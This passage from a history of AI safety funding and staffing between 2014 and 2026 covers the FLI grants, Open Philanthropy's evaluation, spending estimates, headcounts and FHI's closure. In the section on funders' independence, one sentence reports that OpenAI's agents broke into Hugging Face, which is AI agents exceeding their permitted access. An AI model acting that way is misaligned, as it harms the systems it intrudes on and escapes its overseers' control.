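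FLI also funded rival approaches to the same problem. MIRI had studied machines that redesign themselves only after proving that the new design is safe. This is difficult because a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful proof system can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe, so a machine has trouble proving that a successor relying on the same kind of proofs is safe. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge won $36,750 to build software for testing some partial solutions.

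Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA thought the proofs were the wrong tool, because they rest on idealised assumptions about the world. He won $196,650 to study machines that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep the changes that work in practice. The panel did not have to decide which of them was right. Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety of approaches because it thought nobody could yet say which research would prove useful.

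On a rough reading of the project summaries, about half of the competition's money went to AI safety research in the narrow sense. Bostrom's centre received nearly half of that. Most of the rest paid for research such as Wellman's, whose summary is about financial crises rather than the loss of human control over AI.

### The evaluation of April 2017

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), after the projects had run for about a year and a half. It regarded the grant mainly as field-building, an attempt to attract people to AI safety and give the subject more standing, and admitted that this was hard to measure. Many of the judgements came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and was by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

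Without naming most of the projects, Open Philanthropy sorted many of them into groups:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition.
- Six dealt with policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy probably would not have funded them, and thought that some might have gone ahead anyway.
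- Eight belonged to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, who were somewhat likely to have done similar work regardless.
- Two went to CFAR and to SPARC, its summer programme. Open Philanthropy expected both grants to be valuable and had since supported both programmes itself.

These groups include at most 29 of the 37 projects, and fewer if any project belongs to two groups. Dewey had little confidence in his ratings of the promising projects because nobody at Open Philanthropy had studied them in depth.

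The evaluation also repeats FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. FLI's list of publications has 43 entries, but at least five are preprints, working papers or technical reports. One of the technical reports dates from 2013, two years before the competition. The 87 workshops include those that grantees only took part in, and FLI's list of these events includes many talks and panel discussions, as well as two meetings about blockchain.

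Some of the output was clearly relevant. Jacob Steinhardt and others held a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field. MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. FLI's list also includes MIRI's paper on logical induction, but MIRI had other income and might well have written the paper without FLI's grant.

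Open Philanthropy was surprised by how little many of the projects cost. They often ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. It planned to find out why. FLI's email to the finalists is surely part of the reason.

The competition may have influenced US research agencies. Russell persuaded the NSF to include language like FLI's in a call for research on self-monitoring systems. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of the open letter, so the letter may have mattered more than the grants. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the publicity had encouraged DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but it had no specific evidence that it had.

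### Old research under a new name

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety to get money, and then carry on as before. FLI had anticipated this in its advice to applicants, where it called the practice "fishing for money" and promised not to fund such proposals or to renew any it funded by mistake.

The rule is hard to apply because the people best able to start work on a new problem often already work on something close to it. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, for example, openly proposed to extend KeYmaera, his software for proving that machines such as cars and aircraft behave safely. He had already used it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and FLI gave him $200,000 to adapt his methods to machines controlled by AI. The project continued his earlier research, but it also addressed a question FLI had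 asked. To say how much of the work was new, a reviewer would need to know what he would have done without the grant.

Open Philanthropy did not say how many projects worried it, and it did not identify them because it wanted to avoid unfairly harming anyone's reputation. Readers therefore cannot check its concern against the papers. Relabelled work would make the competition look more successful than it was, because papers that the researchers would have written anyway would count as results of the grants.

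### Why the effects remain uncertain

Measuring the effect of the grants would require an estimate of what the same researchers would have done without them. The panel ranked the proposals, so an evaluator could estimate this by comparing the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked rejected applicants, who should have been similar before the awards. If the winners later published much more on AI safety, the grants would be a likely reason. Open Philanthropy did not make this comparison, and its evaluation includes no information about what the rejected applicants did next.

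Open Philanthropy tried to identify the projects that depended on its contribution. About eight of the 37 had been below the cut-off when it decided to add money. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But Open Philanthropy thought FLI might still have funded some of these eight by shrinking other awards. Interest in AI was also growing quickly for other reasons, so some of the winners might have moved into safety research even without the grants.

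Open Philanthropy had an interest in finding that its grant had worked, and FLI's staff read both assessments before publication. Dewey had helped run the competition he was assessing. There were also ties during the selection, when the applicants included one of Open Philanthropy's paid scientific advisers and MIRI's executive director shared a house with two of GiveWell's analysts.

Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in 2015. It also complained that FLI, which was asking it for money, had overstated the number of very strong first-round proposals. In 2017 it concluded that its money had probably added only a little to the competition's effects on the wider field. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. These admissions make the evaluation more believable, but they can't replace a comparison with the rejected applicants.

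The evaluation also came too early to cover the last sixteen months of the longest grants. FLI now marks the programme as completed, but the latest publication it lists was due to appear in 2017. Finding out how many grantees stayed in AI safety would require tracing the 37 teams one by one.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a second competition in 2018 as part of the programme that Musk's gift had started. FLI's documents for that round describe a narrower focus on technical research. Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to help it run a request for technical proposals.

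## Estimates of total spending on the field, 2014 to 2026

Annual spending on AI safety research grew from less than $2 million in 2014 to several hundred million dollars in 2025. Nobody has measured the whole period with a single method. The earliest estimate counts money in the year researchers spent it, while the latest ones mostly count it in the year funders promised it. The estimates also differ in what they count as AI safety research.

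### Farquhar's estimate for 2014 to 2017

Seb Farquhar made the main estimate for the early years in a guest post that AI Impacts published in February 2017. He put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

He added up the budgets of individual organisations. He counted a project if the people running it described it as AI safety work or if others in the field told him it was. For organisations that also worked on other subjects, he included only an estimated share of the budget.

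He tried to assign money to the year the work took place. This mattered most for the FLI grants, because universities often take months to pass grant money to researchers. He assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later.

Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for Bostrom's AI policy centre through FLI. Farquhar listed the centre only under FHI to avoid double counting, but warned that he might have missed other cases of regranting.

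He had no budget figures for companies, so he talked to some of their researchers, and to people outside the companies, about how much time went to safety. He then applied his flat rate of $300,000 a year, which covered overheads and computing.

By his count, few people worked in the field. MIRI had the largest research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as his total for the whole field two years earlier. Google DeepMind probably came second, with three to four full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). He thought OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5.

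The DeepMind figure was based on anecdotes about hiring, and most of those researchers had only just arrived. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $900,000 to $1.2 million in 2017 but much less in 2016. Some of the growth forecast for 2017 therefore came from the same people working a full year.

### Checking the total for 2014

According to Farquhar, FHI and MIRI together spent $1.75 million in 2014. This looks too low, because GiveWell listed revenue of $1,237,557 for MIRI and a budget of about $1 million for FHI. Those add up to about $2.24 million, or 28% more.

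Using MIRI's spending instead of its revenue closes part of the gap. MIRI was saving money in 2014 and spent only $947,787, according to its tax return, which brings the sum down to $1.95 million. For the total to be $1.75 million, FHI must have spent about $800,000 of its $1 million on AI safety.

That is close to the most it could have spent. FHI's 2013 budget, excluding Amlin's money, was about £475,000, or $780,000 at 2014 exchange rates. Adding MIRI's spending gives $1.73 million, almost exactly Farquhar's total.

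The figures match only if all the work FHI did without Amlin's money counts as AI safety, including its work on automation and jobs. If half of FHI's full £700,000 budget went to AI safety, the total for 2014 would be about $1.5 million. Farquhar may also have reached his figure in another way. He described the work as roughly evenly split between the two institutes, which would mean about $875,000 each, somewhat less than MIRI spent. His total is still unlikely to be wrong by more than a few hundred thousand dollars.

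### How fast the field grew at first

By Farquhar's figures, spending rose 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016, an average of 94% a year, and he expected it to rise another 60% in 2017.

These rates depend heavily on how he treated the FLI grants. The individual awards came to about $6.7 million, 37% of which is $2.5 million. If he counted all the awards, they account for about three-quarters of the increase in 2016. But only about half of the competition's money went to AI safety research in the narrow sense. Leaving out the other half would reduce the 2016 total to about $5.3 million and that year's growth to 62%.

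The totals also depend on the year in which grants are counted. FLI paid out about $2.6 million in research grants in 2015. Counting that money in 2015 would raise the year's total to about $5.9 million, and spending on the field would seem to have more than tripled in a single year.

Growth was also uneven. Budgets for research on AI strategy rose by only about 20% in 2016. Farquhar found that more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes that year, up from essentially two in 2014, but most were tiny. The organisations other than MIRI spent an average of less than $100,000 each.

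Farquhar called his figures for 2017 a very loose guess. They left out FLI's next round of grants and a centre that Yoshua Bengio was planning, and he hadn't asked the new research centres how quickly they could hire. Later writers disagree about what he forecast. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives Farquhar's estimate for 2017 as about $9 million.

### Counting grants, up to 2024

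McAleese instead based his own estimate on the grant databases of the larger funds, adding up their grants for reducing risks from advanced AI. His main chart therefore leaves out smaller donors, most academic funding and the companies' own research teams. The yearly total in the chart rose by an average of about $13 million a year.

McAleese's totals for individual years are much less regular, because he counted each grant in full in the year the funder made it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy made a five-year grant of $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley. McAleese's method puts all $11 million in 2021, whereas Farquhar's would put roughly $2.2 million in each of the five years.

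A reader of the overview posted a list of yearly totals, apparently for Open Philanthropy alone, since the 2015 entry is exactly the $1,186,000 it gave to FLI. The totals fall from $43 million in 2017 to $4 million in 2018, then rise to $64 million in 2019, though the amount of research surely varied much less.

Gifts that an organisation saves are even harder to assign to a year. FLI received cryptocurrency valued at $665 million in 2021, which McAleese left out of the chart. Counting it as spending would have made the 2021 total larger than any earlier year's, even though most of the research had not been done. FLI's grants for 2025 totalled $7.08 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders from the online giving platform Manifund. FLI also spends money on its own projects.

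McAleese estimated the 2024 total at $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, provided $13.2 million. The rest included $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from a grants scheme run by OpenAI.

Another reader had earlier projected $189 million for the same year. Most of the difference comes from $30 million for research inside AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, neither of which McAleese counted.

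McAleese's total appears too low when compared with the funders' own figures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that in 2024 the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building. This is more than two and a half times the $63.6 million McAleese found for it, and using the higher figure would raise his 2024 total to about $216 million.

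Some of this gap may reflect a broader definition, which covers security and field-building as well as research. Missing records may also explain some of it. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database still omits several large grants from 2026, including one of $160 million. Likewise, SFF's homepage lists $41 million for all its grants in 2024, about twice the $19.9 million McAleese found for all causes.

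### The jump in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving reported committing $351 million in 2025 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Manifund's bulletin covers 13 funders and was last updated on 1 November 2026. Its figures are partly guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Share |
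|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

The totals are simple sums that count some money twice when one funder gives to another. The missing figure for Astralis makes growth look faster than it was, because the foundation was already making grants before 2026.

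Even the largest entry is uncertain. Manifund's figure of $409 million is the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for other work on global catastrophic risks. The AI list alone totals $324 million, while Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. SFF's $35 million covers all its causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the 89 organisations SFF recommended for funding that year and put AI's share at 86%, or about $30 million.

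The forecasts for 2026 are less reliable. A version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from that summer forecast $350 million from Longview, which advises wealthy donors, by doubling the six-month increase in a running total on Longview's website. By November the forecast had fallen to $200 million, based on a target that Longview has since removed from its site. Over the same months, the forecast for SFF rose from $30 million to $64 million.

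The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is especially hard to interpret. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of recipients. The programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, so a large share of the money may fall outside AI safety research in the narrow sense.

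Manifund has also built Trace, a database of AI safety grants. It contained about $2.8 billion in grants when it launched in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. Much of that increase may come from better records. Manifund says that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that the totals for funders who don't report their giving are Manifund's best guesses.

The main series look like this side by side, in millions of dollars. The figures for 2017 and 2026 are forecasts.

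| What the figures count | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by explicit AI safety projects | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 | – | – | – |
| Grants from selected funds and schemes | – | – | – | – | 111 | – | – |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | – | – | – | – | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Giving by 13 funders | – | – | – | – | – | 566 | 1,852 |

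Growth rates are meaningful only within a single row. The difference between $10.5 million in the top row and $111 million in the next reflects both a change in the field and a change in method. Within one row, Coefficient's commitments rose by 109% in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026 if the forecast is right.

Funders also commit money before it is spent on research. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research. Under Farquhar's rule, only about $58 million of that $138 million would count per year.

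Spending still grew under any plausible correction. Even if only a tenth of the $566 million for 2025 paid for AI safety research in the narrow sense, the total would be $57 million, more than 30 times Farquhar's total for 2014.

### A few large donors

The field has far more funders than in 2014, but most of its money still comes from a few people. Coefficient supplied about 57% of the total McAleese estimated for 2024 and 72% of the total Manifund estimated for 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026, but that figure depends on uncertain forecasts for the OpenAI Foundation and others.

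The funds also rely on a small number of donors, which a count of funds doesn't show. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker. Tallinn's $34 million was about 340 times what he gave MIRI in its fundraising year that began in March 2013.

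The risk of relying on so few sources became clear in 2022. That February, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX created a charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund. McAleese estimates that by August it had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects. That was about three times what the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker supported by many donors, had given to AI safety since 2017.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August, so McAleese counted only grants made before August. Even the $32 million may be too high, because he couldn't tell how many of those grants the fund had paid.

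Much of the money now expected depends on the value of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, forecast that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers every kind of charity, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

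Anthropic has since listed its shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had much of their wealth invested in AI. One person who commented on his questions reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seemed, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if a crash meant AI had stopped improving, but share prices can also collapse while the technology keeps advancing.

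The arrangement could also affect independence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI hired Redwood Research as one of its outside investigators. Coefficient funds Redwood, and Stan argued that outside scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' market value. Some funders have tried to limit such ties. According to Manifund, Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI companies but by default gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.

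### Research inside AI companies

Of the later totals, only the $189 million projection for 2024 includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese separately estimated this spending for four companies by multiplying a guess at the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover offices, benefits, computing and other costs.

McAleese assumed 10 to 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a small London company. He estimated their combined cost at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low even then, because he expected companies to spend far more on computing than non-profits do. The estimate is of little use for 2026, since Anthropic had only 164 employees at the time, according to LinkedIn.

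Deciding which work counts as safety research is harder than estimating salaries. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the answers they prefer. The method can make a model less harmful, but it also makes a better product, so a company could reasonably record the same team's cost as either safety research or product development. An estimate that included all such training would be many times larger than one limited to work on catastrophic risk.

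### Universities and governments

The same difficulty affects university research. McAleese's best guess for academic funding from outside the effective altruism movement was about $1 million a year. His model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million, depending mainly on how much research on related subjects he included. The top of that range is about equal to all the Open Philanthropy funding he found for 2024.

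Governments have begun to pay for work that almost none of them funded before 2015. The National Science Foundation promised $20 million for research on safe learning systems in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, so adding both funders' grants in full counts that $5 million twice. Britain announced £100 million for its taskforce in April 2023, but the taskforce's job included regulation and international coordination as well as research.

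Manifund mentions several newer programmes but doesn't include them in its totals. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that includes money from charities and AI companies as well as public money. DARPA and the National Science Foundation have a joint programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, with awards of about $1.5 million each. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, though the cost to Nvidia may be quite different from the price it would charge a customer.

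### Compared with spending on AI as a whole

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* combines two measures of the money going into AI. Private investors put $211 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, according to the data firm Crunchbase. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets. The two add up to $587 billion, about 1,000 times Manifund's total for AI safety that year.

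The ratio is only a rough guide. The four companies don't separate spending on AI from spending on their other data centres, so some of the $376 billion had nothing to do with AI. AI start-ups also use investors' money to rent computers from these companies, which may then spend it on more equipment, so the two measures can overlap. Manifund's total also excludes safety research inside the companies. If only private investment is counted, the ratio is still about 370 to 1.

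In the first nine months of 2026, the same two measures came to about $984 billion. AI safety spending for the whole year, projected at $1.85 billion from Manifund's figures, would be less than 0.2% of that.

The ticker starts in January 2025, so the comparison for 2014 is cruder. In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for at least $400 million. That is more than 200 times Farquhar's estimate of the whole AI safety field's spending that year. The figure is a purchase price rather than a research budget, and it covers only a small part of the AI industry.

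## Organisations and staff since 2015

By September 2025, just over 100 organisations and research groups were working on AI safety, with the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. In 2014, only two institutes and a few individuals worked on it. The University of Oxford has since closed FHI, and MIRI now spends most of its effort on warning the public and advising governments. AI companies, university centres, newer charities and government agencies now do most of the research.

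The staff figures in this table and the totals for 2025 come from the same list. Its compiler used an AI tool to help find organisations, then looked at their websites and publications and guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety.

| Organisation | Kind | Founded | Main source of money | Safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Company | 2010 | Google | 40 |
| OpenAI | Company | 2015 | Investors and customers | 25 |
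| Anthropic | Company | 2021 | Investors and customers | 40 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University (Berkeley) | 2016 | Open Philanthropy | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University (Cambridge) | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | 25 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Non-profit | 2021 | Donors | 40 |
| METR | Non-profit | 2022 | Donors | 31 |
| MATS | Training programme | 2021 | Donors | 20 |
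| AI Security Institute | Government | 2023 | British government | 75 |
| European AI Office | Government | 2024 | European Union | 50 |

### The new employers

Farquhar counted at most five or six full-time safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI combined at the end of 2016. The 2025 list has 45 technical researchers at the two companies and another 20 people working on policy. One reader of the list thought DeepMind's technical team alone had passed 40. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had 40 technical researchers.

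A company's safety team can also shrink quickly. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Some who left stayed in the field. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment research, moved to Anthropic and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Leike had worked at FHI before he joined OpenAI.

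Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy has funded much of its work, including with a five-year, $11 million grant in 2021. A member disputed the list's figure of 10 and said the centre had about 18 technical researchers.

The Leverhulme Centre opened in Cambridge the same year with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Here the list seems to count too many people. One of the centre's staff thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people did work relevant to governing very powerful AI, which would leave about six. Much of the other university research happens in small groups around a single professor, and few of these have more than 15 people.

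Many of the new non-profits specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what new AI models can do and what dangers they pose. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and it had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Redwood Research had about 10 people in 2025. At that size, Coefficient's recommendation of more than $70 million over two years would be over $3.5 million per person a year, so Redwood will presumably hire quickly, spend heavily on computing, or both.

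Training programmes hardly existed before 2015, apart from the Singularity Institute's fellows programme. FHI began a two-year Research Scholars Programme in 2018 because many applicants for its jobs were too attached to narrow topics. That year, MIRI and CFAR held eight workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. MATS, which started in 2021, pairs trainees with established researchers for a few months. The list includes the 20 staff who run MATS but not its trainees.

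By November 2026 there were enough programmes for cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) to sort them by type. All the programmes it lists are free or funded, and most require neither a doctorate nor earlier machine learning publications. One forecast is that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's entire staff a year earlier. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

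These figures are hard to reconcile with Barnes's complaint that METR can raise the money it needs but can't find enough people. The most likely explanation is that the field has many beginners but few experienced researchers. A fellowship of a few months doesn't prepare someone to run METR's evaluations, and every extra trainee takes up some of an experienced researcher's time. Some fellowships also leave places empty, which suggests that selectors rarely find the applicants they want.

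Governments entered the field last. The British taskforce of 2023 became a permanent institute later that year, and with 75 people it is the largest employer on the 2025 list. Fifty of them do technical work, about 8% of the field's technical staff. The United States also set up an institute in 2023, listed with 10 people. The European AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so much of its staff's work is regulation rather than research.

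### How many people work in the field

The available counts use very different methods. "Technical" staff study AI systems themselves, and the others work on policy, governance or advocacy.

| Date | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 researchers | One participant's memory |
| 2022 | 300 technical, 100 other | List of organisations with guessed sizes |
| September 2025 | 600 technical, 500 other | A longer list by the same compiler |
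| March 2026 | 373 at four AI companies | A columnist's rough estimate |

The number of technical staff doubled in three years, growing by about 26% a year. A curve the compiler fitted to the whole period since 2010 gives 21% a year. AI companies grew much faster. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. Many of the new employees weren't researchers, but safety staff have probably still become a smaller share of everyone working on advanced AI.

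The fivefold rise in other staff is less believable, because the 2025 list includes several bodies with much wider interests, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, as well as the campaign group PauseAI. The European AI Office accounts for a tenth of the total. Google Scholar profiles provide some independent evidence of growth. The compiler found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest there in 2022, and more than 300 by 2025.

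The list is a poor guide to earlier years, because the compiler assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. It therefore shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from 2010, years before DeepMind had a safety team. The total for 2015 comes to about 50 people. A researcher who remembered that year thought there were no more than 30, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high.

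Farquhar's spending estimates support the lower figure. His estimate of $3.28 million for 2015 comes to about $109,000 each for 30 people, a plausible average for salaries and overheads at small non-profits. The list implies more than 100 technical researchers in 2016. His estimate of $6.56 million for that year comes to less than $66,000 for each of them, including computing and office costs, and the money also had to cover people working on policy and strategy.

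The figures for 2025 may instead be too low. The 2022 version of the list implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and a reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising as the compiler found people who had already been in the field. The reader suggested that the true current figure could therefore be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. However, part of the upward revision came from dropping the 2022 version's assumption that organisations start with one person and grow steadily.

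Other readers pointed out missing groups, especially in China, and researchers who do safety work without calling it that. The list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. Even with such errors fixed, the total would depend on what counts as safety work. The list shows MIRI's technical side as having closed in 2024 and its advocacy work as having five people. But MIRI's own figure for late 2025 was about seven people in communications alone, and it also had a governance team and did a little technical research.

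The definition matters most for the companies. Olson (2026) roughly estimated their safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's digest of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the number as 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

The 2025 list has 25 people at OpenAI, one-eighth as many. Six months of hiring can't explain the gap. Olson's total probably includes many people who keep current products from giving harmful answers, which is safety work in the broad sense. Substituting her 373 for the list's 105 people at three of these companies would raise the field's total from about 1,100 to almost 1,400.

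Neither count includes employees who worry about the danger but work on something else. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might already be advancing faster than humans can control, according to 金融界. That is more than three times Olson's count of safety staff.

### The growth and closure of FHI

*Superintelligence* made it much easier for FHI to raise money. The European Research Council, which had apparently turned down FHI's joint application with Cambridge in 2013, awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The gift behind the second grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. The two grants totalled more than three times the amount that Sandberg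 lists for FHI's first decade.

The institute used the money to let researchers set up their own teams. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which became the largest team. Other groups studied biological risks and the ethics of future populations. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and a changing set of interns and visitors, though many of them worked on subjects other than AI.

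In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and from raising money, though FHI later negotiated occasional exceptions. The freeze did damage quickly because FHI relied on a steady supply of new people. Most staff had contracts of two or three years, and FHI had usually renewed only about 30% of them. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI was no larger than it had been in 2017.

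Much of the £13.3 million was still unspent when FHI closed. Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and, later, the freezes. Any funding estimate that counts the whole grant in 2018 therefore includes money for research that never took place.

FHI's former staff describe the university as obstructive. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and the staff began to use "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work. When Jan Kulveit's team wanted to extend its Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world, a donor offered to pay, but the university found it too difficult to accept money that would go to outside software engineers. Every former member Asterisk interviewed thought the Faculty had meant its restrictions to throttle the institute.

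In its public statement, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom says officials told him the university didn't have the capacity to manage FHI.

Some evidence supports the university's position, most of it from FHI's own people. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used their own email service instead of the university's. They once bought a telephone card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the Faculty had to pay. These were small matters, but FHI had also grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers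 weren't philosophers.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to bypass the Faculty and request more autonomy for FHI from the vice-chancellor, but the appeal had gone badly.

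In January 2023 Bostrom released a 1996 email of his that contained racist language, along with an apology, because a critic was about to publish it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned. The university later told him that the email had played no part in its decision to close the institute. His suspension still left FHI without its director for more than half a year while its future was in doubt.

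Senior staff looked for ways to save FHI. They considered hiring a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these plans succeeded, partly because the researchers valued their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

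The surviving testimony is one-sided. The Faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, Sandberg worked at FHI from its early days, and Asterisk receives money from FHI's largest funder. FHI's admissions therefore deserve more weight than its complaints. Sandberg concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same Faculty, was able to operate under the same administration, so the rules alone did not make FHI's closure inevitable.

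### MIRI after 2017

Cryptocurrency remained important to MIRI after McCaleb's gift. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of ether, gave MIRI about $764,000 worth of it in 2017, nearly a third of the total from that year's fundraiser. In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to the institute. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied $1.46 million of that.

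In May 2021 a donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in tokens of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency project, and Buterin gave it $4.4 million in ether. Together the gifts equalled about three years of MIRI's spending, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024. MIRI could spend only $2.5 million of the first gift each year, under the donor's terms, so that gift would last at least six years. MIRI held no formal fundraiser from 2020 to 2024.

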